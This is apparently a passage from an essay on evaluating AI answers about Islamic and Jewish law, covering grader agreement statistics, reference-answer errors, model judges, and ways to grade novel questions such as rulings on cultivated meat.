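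They therefore chose GPT-4o as the judge for the whole dataset. In Arabic, it agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was barely above the lower threshold. Each figure is based on only 48 outputs. If the marks were "yes" or "no" and about evenly divided, the margin of error on an alpha of 0.69 would be roughly 0.2 either way, so the difference between the languages could be due to chance.

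Moderate agreement in Arabic matters for one of the study's main findings, that models do worse in that language. When GPT-4o switched from English to Arabic, its share of fully wrong answers rose only from 17 to 19 percent. Its share of partially correct answers rose from 38 to 53 percent, which accounts for most of the drop in fully correct answers. The finding therefore depends mainly on the line between "partially" and "fully" correct, which is probably the hardest one to draw consistently. If the judge was stricter about completeness in Arabic, the models' knowledge might differ less between the languages than their scores do.

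Elmahjub and colleagues measured agreement on harder material. Their benchmark, IslamicLegalBench, has 718 items from seven schools. One law professor extracted the reference answers directly from authoritative books, so the researchers considered an agreement check unnecessary at that stage. To check the grading, two experts in Islamic law graded 140 answers from the moderate and difficult tasks, such as listing the conditions of a contract or explaining the reason for a rule. Neither expert saw the other's marks or the model judge's.

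| Kappa between | Score | Hallucination flag |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| The judge (OpenAI's o3) and one expert | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| The judge and the other expert | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The judge and the experts, on average | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The hallucination flag adds little independent evidence. Under the manual, graders must flag every incorrect answer and never flag a correct answer or a refusal, so they make a separate decision only about partially correct answers.

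The main text gives the overall agreement between the judge and the experts as 0.816, the average kappa for the flag, and then restates it as 81.6 percent, although kappa is not a percentage of answers. If half the answers deserved a flag, a kappa of 0.816 would mean raw agreement of about 91 percent, and if only 13 percent deserved one, it would mean about 96 percent. Taken literally, "81.6 percent" would mean that the judge and the experts disagreed on nearly one answer in five, but they probably disagreed on fewer than one in ten.

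The judge agreed with each expert more closely than the experts agreed with each other, possibly because it compares two texts more consistently. If each expert makes a careless mistake on one answer in ten, independently of the other, they will agree on 82 percent of correct-or-incorrect marks. A judge that made no such mistakes would agree with each of them on 90 percent.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

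Both studies measure whether graders agree that an answer matches a reference, not whether they agree on the law. In the FiqhQA study, the judge's prompt leaves out the question and never mentions Islamic law. Elmahjub and colleagues told their graders to treat the reference as the sole basis for identifying hallucinations.

Suppose the reference for the estate of 90,000 wrongly gave 45,000 as the brother's relied-upon share. Two careful graders who followed instructions would pass every answer that gave him 45,000 and fail every answer that gave him nothing. Their kappa would be 1, and it would still be 1 if somebody then corrected the reference and the graders reversed all their marks.

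An omission from the reference can have the same effect. The reference for one item lists six conditions that Abu Hanifa set for a *salam* contract. Suppose the professor had overlooked a seventh on the page, and a model included it. The two experts and the judge might well flag the seventh condition as invented, and their agreement would make the mistake look like a reliable result.

This possibility affects how to read the differences between schools. On English questions, GPT-4o gave fully correct answers to 56 percent of the Hanafi items but only 37 percent of the Maliki ones. Atif and colleagues suggest that this is because more Hanafi material is available online. But their team also knew Hanafi law best, so the Hanafi references may contain fewer mistakes, which would also raise the scores. In English, five of the six models did better on Hanafi than on Maliki items and the sixth did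 equally well on both, as one would expect under either explanation. The alphas can't show which explanation is right, because the people and the judge all compared answers with the same references. Testing the explanations would require Maliki and Hanafi scholars to answer the questions themselves.

### Experts without the reference

Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, come closer to this with IslamicTurathBench. It has 3,465 items from 35 books in seven fields of Islamic scholarship, including law. Three professors of Islamic studies answered 148 of the questions without seeing the references. They had 72 hours and could not consult books or search engines.

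| Type of question | Professors' average score | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.884 | 1.000 |
| Open question, from memory | 0.748 | 0.771 |
| Open question about a supplied passage | 0.632 | 0.928 |
| All | 0.754 | 0.900 |

These scores show how well the professors agreed with the references. Gaben and colleagues do not report how well the professors agreed with each other, and they released only averages to protect the professors' privacy. An average does not show whether the professors made the same errors. There were 46 multiple-choice questions, so the three professors gave 138 answers if nobody skipped one, and their score of 0.884 means that 122 were right and 16 wrong. The score would be about the same whether all three rejected the official answer to the same five questions or the 16 errors fell on 16 different questions. In the first case, if they also chose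 the same alternative each time, those official answers are probably mistaken. In the second, at least two of the three professors answered each question correctly, and the errors were probably slips or gaps in individual knowledge.

The professors probably had gaps in their knowledge, because each answered questions from all seven fields. The researchers therefore describe the panel as a generalist baseline, not a ceiling for specialists. The low score on supplied passages is harder to explain, since the professors had the text in front of them. They may have understood the passages but written brief answers that left out elements of the reference. If so, their score of 0.632 reflects their writing style more than their knowledge.

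The same project provides better evidence about the references. After a trial run, automated checks flagged 462 questions, mostly because leading models did badly on them or two model judges disagreed about the answers. Experts reviewed all 462 and corrected 112. They revised 78 reference answers and changed the official option on 12 multiple-choice questions. Their alpha was 0.81. It measures agreement about what the questions and references should say, which is closer to agreement about the law than what the FiqhQA and IslamicLegalBench figures measure. But the checks were unlikely to flag a mistaken reference if the models made the same mistake, and the other 3,003 questions did not go through this second review.

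None of the three projects shows how often five Hanafi muftis, say, would give the same ruling if they answered separately.

### Separating slips from doctrine

Even without a reference, graders can disagree because one of them misread an answer or because they hold different views of the law. Testers can distinguish these cases by asking each grader to mark some of the answers twice.

Suppose three Sephardi and three Ashkenazi rabbis mark 200 answers as correct or incorrect. The tester gives them complete facts but only the label "halakha". Several weeks later, each rabbi marks 50 of the same answers again, mixed with new ones so that he is less likely to recognize them.

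Suppose also that each rabbi, through tiredness or misreading, gives 5 percent of answers a mark that contradicts his own view. His two marks for an answer will match if he slips both times or not at all, which happens in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent, of cases. Two rabbis who hold the same view will match each other at the same rate. If the rabbis agree with each other less often than they agree with themselves, they probably hold different views.

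Now suppose the branches differ on the subject of 40 of the 200 answers, such as rice at Passover. On these, a Sephardi and an Ashkenazi rabbi give the same mark only if exactly one of them makes a mistake, which happens 9.5 percent of the time.

| Marks compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The same rabbi on two occasions | 90.5% |
| Two rabbis from the same branch | 90.5% |
| Two rabbis from different branches | 74.3% |
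| All pairs of rabbis | 80.8% |

The other rows show that slips account for 9.5 of the 19.2 points of disagreement, and the difference between the branches accounts for the rest, slightly more than half. A tester who saw only the 80.8 percent might conclude that the rabbis were careless or the instructions were vague. She can also use the table to estimate the number of disputed answers. Rabbis from different branches agree 90.5 percent of the time on an undisputed answer and 9.5 percent of the time on a disputed one, a difference of 81 points. Across all the answers, agreement between the branches is 16.2 points below 90.5 percent, and 16.2 / 81 is 20 percent, or 40 answers out of 200. In a real study she would also correct for chance, and the estimate would be much less exact.

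Two rabbis from the same branch may also agree with each other less often than each agrees with himself when he grades the same answers again. The branch may itself be divided, as Ashkenazi authorities are over peanuts, or the rabbis may have understood the instructions differently. Asking each to name the source he relied on would help show which. A rabbi who remembers his earlier mark will also probably repeat it, even if it was a mistake, and this would make disagreements caused by mistakes look like differences of doctrine.

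The tester should decide on the branches before she looks at the marks. There are ten ways to divide six rabbis into two groups of three, and one of them will show the largest gap even if all the disagreement is random. The split between Sephardi and Ashkenazi rabbis therefore has a one-in-ten chance of showing the largest gap even if the branches make no difference. With four rabbis from each branch there are 35 possible splits, so the same result would be much stronger evidence that the branches differ.

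### What more graders can do

If graders disagree because of slips, averaging their marks helps, because different people usually slip on different answers. Researchers describe this with reliability, the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the answers and not from the graders. If one grader has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k graders:

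reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single grader has a reliability of 0.60, three graders have 1.8 / 2.2, or 0.82.

| Graders | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.94 |

The second grader adds 0.15, while going from five graders to ten adds only 0.06. When scholars' time is scarce, it usually makes sense to have two or three people grade many answers rather than ten people grade a few.

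Averaging can't remove a doctrinal split. If three Sephardi rabbis pass "Yes, you may eat rice at Passover" and three Ashkenazi rabbis fail it, the average mark is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 with 30 rabbis from each branch. A majority vote fails the answer if the tester recruits four Ashkenazi rabbis and two Sephardi ones, and passes it if those numbers are reversed. Adding rabbis in the same proportions doesn't make the result more correct, though it does make it more certain.

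The formula still holds for a mixed panel in the narrow sense that another ten rabbis, recruited in the same proportions, would give nearly the same averages. But those averages would measure a mixture of two bodies of law, and no community follows that mixture. The tester should instead average the marks within each branch and report two results.

### Rubrics and comparisons in secular law

Lawyers also disagree about the quality of legal work, and researchers have studied how to grade it without a reference answer. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practicing lawyers grade AI work on 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause or drafting questions for jurors. The researchers produced answers at three levels by telling a model to be excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth and precision. For some tasks, a lawyer scored the three answers with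 a rubric, an expert's list of criteria with points for each. For others, the lawyer saw two answers at a time and chose the better one.

| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the lawyers' combined ranking and the intended one | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgments that favored the higher level (chance is 50%) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

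A majority vote can correct many individual errors when graders share a standard but apply it imperfectly. In the comparisons, a lawyer chose the higher-level answer only two times in three, but an average of 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently had a 67 percent chance of choosing the higher level, the majority would choose it about 93 percent of the time.

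The rubrics did badly partly because their criteria rarely distinguished the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared how answers at different levels scored on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. A rubric for the inheritance question could have the same fault. If it gave one point for naming Abu Hanifa and one for the figure of 90,000, a clear explanation and a muddled one would both get two points.

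The advantage of comparisons may be overstated, because the better answers tended to be longer and lawyers may have preferred them for their length. To test this, the researchers rewrote some lower-level answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, then asked returning lawyers to compare 300 such pairs. On certain assumptions, about 66 percent of the lawyers' preference for the higher level was associated with length. If the same share applies to the overall figure of 66.9 percent, removing the effect of length would lower it to about 56 percent. However, length may be part of quality, since a careful legal answer often has more exceptions to cover.

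The other reason is that the three levels differ in the instructions given to the model, which asked for qualities such as depth and nuance but not legal errors. The study therefore shows that comparisons recovered this ordering much better than the supplied rubrics did, but not that they are better at catching a wrong statement of law.

When a religious question has a settled answer, choosing the better of two responses doesn't show whether the chosen one is correct. If one model says the brother gets everything and another says he gets 45,000 under the relied-upon opinion, a Hanafi grader can choose the less bad answer, but both are wrong. If a panel compares "rice is permitted" with "rice is forbidden", the winner depends on which branch has more graders. Comparisons are more useful for judging the reasoning in two answers that both reach an acceptable ruling.

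In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen professors of contract law made 2,918 comparisons between answers by their colleagues and by AI models, without knowing who had written which. They chose the answer they would rather give a student, and could also flag any answer as likely to harm the student's learning. They preferred the AI answers about 75 percent of the time, and flagged 3.5 percent of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12 percent of their colleagues' answers. An insider grader could also compare two answers and flag either one for misstating the school's law.

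All sixteen professors teach from the same casebook, so they are somewhat like graders from one seminary. When two or more of them compared the same AI and human answers, they agreed about 77 percent of the time on questions of legal policy, 68 percent on recalling cases or statutes, and 65 percent on both recalling doctrine and hypothetical cases. Surprisingly, agreement was highest on policy, where there is often no single right answer. Perhaps both answers to a doctrine question were often correct, so the choice depended on taste.

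Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors share a professional standard, because agreement on each question is usually well above the lowest figure that the professors' general preference for AI answers would allow. A kappa-style calculation gives this conclusion weaker support. The professors chose the AI answer in about 76 percent of these comparisons, and two professors choosing at random at that rate would agree in 0.76² + 0.24², or about 63 percent, of cases. The 77 percent agreement on policy is clearly higher than this, but the 65 percent on doctrine is barely higher. The calculation is rough because the preference for AI varied from question to question. Still, the evidence for a shared standard looks much stronger on policy than on doctrine.

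### Checking a model judge

All of these projects also use model judges, but they check them in different ways. Salinas and colleagues measured how often Llama-4 Maverick chose the same answer as the majority of professors. They tested each professor against the majority of the others in the same way, and the model did about as well as the most typical professor. This method suits religious law better than comparison with a reference, because the judge has to match what experts think, not only what a text contains. A tester could measure whether a judge agrees with the majority of Hanafi graders as often as a typical Hanafi grader does. She would still need to check why it agrees, because longer answers won more often in the professors' study, and a judge that merely favored long answers would have matched the majority fairly well.

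Agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence. Gaben and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash score each open answer from 0 to 1, and the judges' alpha was 0.944. This is far higher than any figure for human experts in these studies, but both judges read the same reference and could easily make the same mistakes. They still differed by more than 0.2 on 18.4 percent of the answers, and a third model had to decide those cases. Alpha was high despite these differences because the quality of the ten systems' answers varied much more.

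A judge may also favor models from its own company, as Salinas and colleagues warn. GPT-4o marked its own answers in the FiqhQA study, where it came first in English and joint first in Arabic. In IslamicLegalBench, OpenAI's o3 marked OpenAI's GPT-5, which came first with 67.65 percent correct, against 65.63 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A slight bias could explain that two-point lead. Salinas and colleagues avoided the problem by using a judge from Meta to rank models from other companies.

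An agreement coefficient does not show whether the judge is too lenient. Suppose one of the graders in the earlier example of 100 mostly correct answers is a model judge. If the 14 disagreements split evenly, the judge and the scholar each pass 87 answers. If the judge passes all 14 and the scholar fails them, the judge passes 94 and the scholar 80. Alpha stays at 0.38 and kappa rises to 0.41, even though the judge now overstates the tested model's score by 14 points. Testers should therefore publish both pass rates along with the coefficient.

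They should also check the judge separately for each school. A judge might do well overall but misread Maliki terms. Atif and colleagues' sample contains only 12 Maliki answers in each language. If the judge wrongly marked one Maliki answer in ten, a sample of 12 would have a 28 percent chance of containing none of its mistakes. With 30 answers, that chance would fall to about 4 percent.

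## Grading answers to questions the school has not yet ruled on

Every reference answer discussed so far is based on an existing ruling. A novel question has no such ruling, so graders have to work out the law themselves before they can mark an answer. Atif and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting FiqhQA to the schools' established positions, but chatbot users will also ask questions those positions don't cover.

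### How a school gets a new ruling

Jurists have several ways to answer a question that their books don't mention, and some of them lead outside the school.

Analogy extends a known rule to new facts, as in Hamdeh's example of marijuana. The result stays within the school if the jurist starts from a rule the school accepts and respects the school's limits on analogy.

*Takhrij* means deriving a ruling from the school's own earlier cases instead of from the Quran and hadith. Of all these methods, it is the most likely to produce a ruling that belongs to the named school. For example, classical Hanafi books say that if a leech sucks so much blood from a man that the blood would have flowed by itself, he has to repeat his ablution. Modern Hanafis apply this rule to blood drawn with a syringe, and a grader can check each step of that reasoning in Hanafi terms. Shafi'is don't need the comparison,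 because in their school bleeding does not break ablution.

Some jurists practice *ijtihad*, fresh reasoning from the sources, within their school's method, and their conclusions can still count as the school's. Others don't confine themselves to one school. In January 2023, Singapore's Fatwa Committee permitted protein made from insects. *From Lab to Table* (2024), a booklet from Singapore's Islamic Religious Council (MUIS), acknowledges that the Shafi'i school, which most Singaporean Muslims follow, considers insects unclean and forbids eating them. The committee relied instead on Ibn Ashur, a Tunisian scholar of the Maliki school, who counted as unclean only what is harmful or what everyone regards as impure. It also cited its own 2009 fatwa allowing a food coloring made from insects. A grader should mark this ruling wrong if a model presents it as Shafi'i law, but right if the question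 was what Singapore's official committee permits.

A fiqh academy is a council of jurists, usually from several schools, who study expert papers and adopt a joint resolution. The resolution does not belong to any one school, though a school's jurists may later adopt it. In Jewish law, new rulings mostly come from responsa, in which a rabbi argues from the Talmud, the codes and earlier responsa. A responsum based on accepted sources contributes to halakha, but other rabbis decide over time how much weight it has, and branches may differ on whether to accept it.

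### Cultivated meat in Jewish law

Producers of cultivated meat take cells from an animal and grow them in a tank of nutrients. Rabbis have had to decide whether the cells must come from a kosher species, and whether someone must slaughter the animal first, since Jewish law forbids eating flesh taken from a living one. They have also had to decide whether the product is meat, which Jews may not eat with dairy food, or *pareve*, meaning neither meat nor dairy.

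On 14 November 2017, the law committee of the Conservative movement, a non-Orthodox branch of Judaism, voted 20 to 1 to approve a responsum by Nevins (2017), *The Kashrut of Cultured Meat*. Nevins summarizes it in *Lab Grown Meat*, writing that the source animal's species matters but that the ban on flesh from a living animal does not carry over to later generations of cells. He thought the product was arguably pareve but found enough doubt to treat it as meat.

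David Lau, then Israel's Ashkenazi chief rabbi, reached a more lenient conclusion in a January 2023 letter to Aleph Farms, an Israeli company that grows beef from cells. According to Gross, in *Kosher cheeseburgers?*, Lau reasoned that the product was kosher and pareve because its cells came from embryos, which are separate from the mother and are not food. But he ruled that if the company sold it as real meat and made it look and smell like meat, nobody could eat it with dairy, because people might get used to the combination and do the same with ordinary beef. Lau limited the ruling to Aleph Farms and the process it used at the time.

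Lau may not have had the facts right. TRT World's *Steak grown from cow cells?* reports that the company says it collects cells from a living animal. The two accounts may be compatible, for example if the embryo came from a living cow. But if the cells came from the cow's own flesh, Lau's argument about embryos would not apply.

The Orthodox Union (OU), the most prominent kosher certifier in the United States, disagreed with Lau about the pareve status. In *High Steaks*, a 2024 interview in the OU's magazine, *Jewish Action*, the head of the OU's kosher division, Rabbi Menachem Genack, says he consulted many authorities, who were divided. Rabbi Asher Weiss held that anything with all the characteristics of meat is meat. Rabbi Hershel Schachter held that cultivated meat is meat only by rabbinic law, as chicken is. Others considered it pareve. The OU adopted the strictest view, that it is meat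 by biblical law, and requires cells from a properly slaughtered kosher animal. Weiss and Schachter would both forbid a cultivated cheeseburger, but a rabbi in doubt about a particular dish could be more lenient if he followed Schachter.

The OU's first certification, in September 2023, was for chicken from the Israeli company SuperMeat. The cells come from fertilized eggs before any blood spots appear, so no slaughter is necessary. The Forward's *Orthodox Union certifies Israeli brand of lab-grown meat as kosher* reported that the OU had classed the product as meat. But in the 2024 interview, Genack says the OU has not yet decided whether chicken from egg cells is meat or pareve. A tester who took the reference answer from the news report might have recorded a decision the OU hadn't made.

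### Cultivated meat in Islamic law

Singapore's Fatwa Committee announced its ruling on cultivated meat on 3 February 2024. MUIS's *Fatwa on cultivated meat* (2024) permits it on three conditions: the cells must come from an animal that Muslims may eat, every ingredient must be halal (permissible), and the product must be clean and non-toxic. The committee based its ruling on the maxim that beneficial things are permitted unless proven otherwise, and on the aims of preserving life and protecting the environment. According to Daily Excelsior's *Muslims in Singapore now allowed to consume lab-cultivated meat*, the country's mufti said that leaving the question to future generations would risk a larger crisis.

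The booklet treats an animal's embryo as part of its mother, citing a hadith that slaughtering the mother counts as slaughtering the fetus, so anyone who wants to use a cow's embryo must slaughter the cow. Lau treated the embryo as separate from its mother and concluded that the ban on flesh from a living animal does not apply to its cells. Each premise has support in its own tradition, so a grader has to know which one the model was supposed to use.

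The booklet follows jurists who do not require slaughter for embryos from eggs. But three Saudi scholars cited by Smithsonian Magazine concluded that chicken grown by the company GOOD Meat was not halal, because its cells came from a chick embryo. FoodNavigator-Asia's *Not halal just yet* (2024) reported that Singapore sets a stricter standard for certification than for permissibility. Under its certification rules, the cells must come from animals that have already been slaughtered. "Is it halal in Singapore?" could therefore refer to permissibility or certification, and an answer could be right for one and wrong for the other.

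The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, permitted cultivated meat at its session in Doha on 4–8 May 2025. Its resolution, *Shari’ah Ruling on the Consumption and Marketing of Cultivated Meat* (2025), excludes forbidden growth media such as flowing blood and requires supervision by a credible authority. The condition on cells is hard to interpret in English. It allows cells from an animal that is "lawful to eat if it is alive", or from one slaughtered by Islamic law where slaughter is required. This could mean that cells from any living cow are allowed, because Muslims may eat beef. It more likely refers to animals such as fish, which Muslims may eat without slaughtering them, and a cow would still have to be slaughtered. A tester should settle this from the Arabic before writing a reference answer.

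Malaysia's national committee, whose later fatwa FoodBev describes, explicitly requires slaughtered animals.

| Date | Authority | Ruling | Source of the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Conservative law committee | Kosher; treat as meat | A kosher species, with no need for slaughter |
| January 2023 | Chief Rabbi Lau | Kosher; pareve if sold as a substitute | Embryos, in Aleph Farms' process only |
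| September 2023 | Orthodox Union | SuperMeat's chicken is kosher | Fertilized eggs, before blood spots appear |
| February 2024 | Singapore's Fatwa Committee | Permitted | Lawful animals; already slaughtered, for certification |
| May 2025 | International Islamic Fiqh Academy | Permitted | Lawful animals, with unclear wording about living ones |
| After May 2025 | Malaysia's national committee | Permitted | Slaughtered animals |

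All six authorities allow Jews or Muslims to eat cultivated meat under at least some conditions. They disagree mostly about what those conditions are, so a judge who compared only the verdicts would miss most of the disagreement.

### Electricity on the Sabbath

An older dispute, over using electricity on the Sabbath, shows how long rabbis can take to settle a new question. Jewish law forbids certain kinds of work on the Sabbath, including lighting a fire and building. When electric light arrived in the late nineteenth century, many rabbis reasoned that heating a filament until it glows amounts to lighting a fire. That argument does not cover a fan or a telephone. Rabbi Yitzchak Schmelkes argued in the 1890s that starting a current creates something new, which rabbinic law forbids. In the twentieth century, the authority known as the Chazon Ish held that completing a circuit is a form of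 building, which the Torah itself forbids. Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach rejected both arguments, but he still told people not to switch on appliances without great need, because Jews had come to treat doing so as forbidden.

Orthodox rabbis agree almost unanimously that one may not switch on an ordinary appliance on the Sabbath, but after more than a century they still have not agreed on the reason. The reason matters in other cases. An LED has no glowing filament, so a rabbi whose only argument was about fire needs another argument to prohibit it. The reason also determines whether the prohibition is biblical or rabbinic, and a rabbinic one is easier to set aside for a patient who is ill but not in danger. A test would have to ask for the grounds as well as the verdict to show that the question is still partly open.

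### When graders help to make the law

Hanafis have a long-established position on the absent funeral prayer, and a grader who marks an answer about it is reporting that position. The school has not yet settled on a position on cultivated meat, so a Hanafi grader's opinion is one of many that will help form it. If ten respected Hanafi muftis approve an answer about cultivated meat and other Hanafis follow them, the muftis have helped make that answer correct. They can still identify a misquoted precedent or a broken rule of analogy. But even after they agree on every text, they still have to make a judgment, as Dworkin's account of hard cases would predict, and they have no earlier ruling to check it against.

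This makes agreement between graders harder to interpret. According to The Yeshiva World, Schachter, Weiss and Rabbi Yosef Zvi Rimon all took part in the OU's certification of SuperMeat. If a tester asked each of them whether that chicken is kosher and all three said yes, their answers would not be independent. The Muslim rulings are also connected. According to SFDA (2024), the academy held a symposium with the Saudi Food and Drug Authority. It then reviewed the symposium's recommendations before ruling. *A review of the discussions on cultivated meat from the Islamic perspective* recommended that bodies like the academy deliberate on the question, which suggests that Muslim scholars expected the academy's view to carry weight.

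This is not improper, since both traditions value consultation and a junior jurist often ought to defer to a senior one. But deference reduces what a tester can learn from a panel. If ten graders all pass an answer and six of them are following the same teacher, the panel contains at most five separate judgments, and if the teacher made a mistake, six marks are wrong. An agreement coefficient would not reveal the deference or the mistake.

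Testers have at least four ways to grade answers despite these problems. They can grade the reasoning, collect rulings before the experts confer, wait for an authority to rule, or ask the model to forecast how experts will divide.

### Grading the derivation

If no verdict is established, a grader can still assess how the model reached its own. For each answer, she might check:

1. Does it admit that the question is new?
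2. Are its precedents real, and does the school accept them?
3. Does it explain which feature of the precedent carries over to the new case?
4. Does it deal with the strongest precedent on the other side?
5. Is its conclusion no firmer than the argument allows?

Models may often fail the first check. Elmahjub and colleagues found that six of nine models accepted false premises in questions about Islamic law more than 40 percent of the time, and the worst did so 86 percent of the time. If asked "Why did Ibn Abidin permit cultivated meat?", such a model might invent a reason. The right reply is that he died in 1836 and never discussed it. That reply correctly reports the state of the law, so it differs from "I don't know", which FiqhQA counts as abstaining.

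The precedents for cultivated meat show how much skill the other checks need. Jewish Link's *Lab-Grown Meat*, an article by Rabbi Jachter, sets out several:

- The Talmud tells of rabbis who created an animal by mystical means and ate it. Later authorities held that the ban on flesh from a living animal does not apply to such a creature, and one wrote that its meat may be eaten with milk. Schachter reportedly concluded that cultivated meat isn't legally meat either, whatever animal it comes from.
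- A thief who grinds a stolen brick to dust has changed it irreversibly, because even if someone made the dust into a brick again, it would be a new brick. Rabbi Shlomo Aviner argued that cultivated meat is likewise a new entity, and compared it to gelatin, which some authorities permit even from non-kosher animals.
- In the miracle of Hanukkah, a small amount of olive oil burned for eight days. Rabbi Yaakov Ariel cited an earlier argument that the additional oil counted as olive oil because it came from the original oil. By the same reasoning, he treated cells grown from meat as meat.

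Weiss relies on another story, which Genack recounts. Two thighs of meat fell from heaven in front of a rabbi, who asked his colleagues whether the meat was kosher. Nobody suggested that it might not be meat, so Weiss infers that anything indistinguishable from meat is meat.

Jachter reports that most authorities reject the comparison with the mystical animal because its creators used supernatural means. The objection is reasonable, but the meat from heaven and the Hanukkah oil were supernatural too. A grader who fails an answer for using the story of the animal but passes one for using the stories of the meat or the oil needs to explain the difference. Weiss might reply that if even meat from heaven counts as meat, meat grown from a cow's cells surely does. A strong answer would include this argument, and a grader could give credit for it without agreeing with Weiss.

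Derivations can also depend on facts that a jurist is not trained to check. MUIS repeats a claim that a few cells could produce 175 million burgers, which would otherwise take about 440,000 cattle. But The Forward notes that nobody yet knows whether large-scale production will be more sustainable than ordinary farming. If a model bases its ruling on environmental benefit, someone other than the jurist may have to grade the environmental claim.

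Graders may also give better marks to arguments for conclusions they already hold. To detect this, the tester can ask each grader for her own ruling beforehand, then give her equally careful arguments for both sides. Suppose graders who think the meat is pareve give arguments for pareve an average of 8 out of 10 and arguments for meat an average of 5, while the other graders do the reverse. The marks would then depend heavily on whether the grader agrees with the conclusion. Of the four methods, grading the derivation takes the most expert time, but it is the only one that directly tests whether the model can reason as a jurist does.

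### Collecting rulings before graders confer

Testers can learn more from a panel if each expert writes down a ruling, the reasons for it and a level of confidence before hearing from the others. The experts can then discuss the question and revise their rulings, and the testers keep both versions. If the first round splits six to four and the second is unanimous, the reference should record the split, along with any argument that changed the experts' minds.

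The OU's advisers gave at least three answers about whether cultivated meat is meat before the OU adopted one policy. A tester who used only that policy as the reference would mark Schachter's answer wrong, although he was one of the people the OU consulted.

Asking experts directly also avoids secondhand errors. Genack reports that Schachter considers cultivated meat rabbinically meat. Jewish Link, citing a journal, reports that he permits even cultivated pork. Perhaps he changed his mind, or the two reports cover different parts of his view. A signed answer from Schachter would be a better reference than either report.

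Experts learn facts as well as opinions from consultation, so keeping them apart can leave them less informed. Before ruling, members of Singapore's committee visited a production facility, and OU reviewers watched someone extract stem cells from an egg. The tester should therefore first give every expert the same description of the process, including where the cells come from. Otherwise, one rabbi may assume they come from embryos and another from a muscle sample, and the tester will learn nothing about the law from their disagreement. Experts with the same education will also share its influence even when they answer separately, so the panel still needs people from several seminaries.

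### Questions decided after the training data ends

Testers can also use questions that an authority decided after the model's training data ended. If the data ended in December 2024, it could not include the academy's resolution of May 2025. The tester asks the model what the academy would decide and compares its answer with the resolution. This takes little expert time, since the academy has already decided the question.

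The model may have seen much of the answer elsewhere, though. By December 2024, the Singapore fatwa had been public for ten months, and the Jeddah symposium had taken place. The academy's resolution makes six main demands, about the source of the cells, the growth medium, supervision, disclosure to consumers, safety, and not replacing conventional meat. A model that copied Singapore's three conditions would match the demands about the medium and safety, and at least part of the one about cells. It could therefore get about half of the resolution right without any legal reasoning. Testers should score a simple baseline that repeats the most recent earlier ruling in the same way, and measure how far the model improves on it.

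A ruling's publication date can also be misleading. The academy adopted the resolution in May, but its English page is dated 20 November 2025, and news of the decision may have circulated in between. A model that can search the web could look up the answer. Testers also can't use a question on newer models whose training data includes the answer, so they need a steady supply of new questions, but academies and rabbinical committees rule on only a limited number each year.

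One possible test question, still open, is whether Singapore's Islamic council would certify Aleph Farms' cultivated steak as halal. Singapore has approved the steak for sale, and the company plans to launch it in restaurants there in 2027 (Chakraborty, 2026, *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore after regulatory approval*). Under the rules in its 2024 booklet, the council would have to refuse cells from an unslaughtered animal, and it certifies only producers with a facility in Singapore. A tester could record models' predictions now and grade them if the council decides. The grades would show whether the models had predicted this council's decision, but they would not establish the correct Shafi'i ruling, since the council's committee has already departed from the Shafi'i school on insects.

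### Forecasting how experts will divide

When experts are likely to disagree, a tester can ask the model what share of them will support each ruling. Suppose a panel of rabbis divides over cultivated beef: 60 percent hold that it is biblically meat, 30 percent that it is rabbinically meat, and 10 percent that it is pareve. A model had forecast 50, 30 and 20 percent. To score the forecast, the tester takes the difference for each ruling, squares it and adds up the results:

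(0.6 − 0.5)² + (0.3 − 0.3)² + (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02

Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast gets 0. A model that put all its confidence in the leading view would score (0.6 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26.

| Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.02 |
| One third each | 0.13 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.26 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 1.26 |

The confident model picked the most popular ruling but did worse than an uninformed one that divided its forecast equally. This scoring is useful on a new question because a model that presents an unresolved dispute as settled scores poorly even when it picks the majority's side.

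Small panels make the scores noisy. If all rabbis would divide 60/30/10 and the tester recruits ten at random, a model that forecast exactly 60/30/10 would still have an average error of 0.054 because of chance in who was picked. With 100 rabbis, the average would fall to about 0.005. Ten graders are usually enough to tell a good forecast from a completely overconfident one, but not to tell an error of 0.02 from one of 0.05. Few schools have 100 experts willing to take part, so the tester should average over many questions.

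Published votes often can't replace a panel because they don't show how each member would have ruled independently. The Conservative committee's vote of 20 to 1 shows only how many members approved Nevins's responsum, and a member could vote for it without accepting every argument in it. Nevins's own summary gives the vote as 21 to 1, but the approved text lists 20 names in favor, so a tester should use 20.

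A model can predict experts' answers well without being able to do their work. If it had learned that large kosher agencies tend to choose the strictest respectable view, because their label has to satisfy as many customers as possible, it could have predicted the OU's policy on cultivated meat without knowing any of the Talmudic stories. A rabbi who decides the question has to give reasons, and he would not usually justify a new ruling by saying that most of his colleagues will agree. Similarly, Hart's judge is not predicting his own behavior when he calls a rule valid.

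The majority can also be mistaken by the school's own later standards. In the Hanafi marriage case, later jurists preferred a report that the school's authoritative manuals had left out. A model that perfectly forecast the views of the manuals' authors would have given almost no weight to the opinion the school came to rely on. Experts can share a factual error, too. If every rabbi on a panel believed that a steak came from embryonic cells when it came from a cow's muscle, the best forecast would predict their ruling on a different product.

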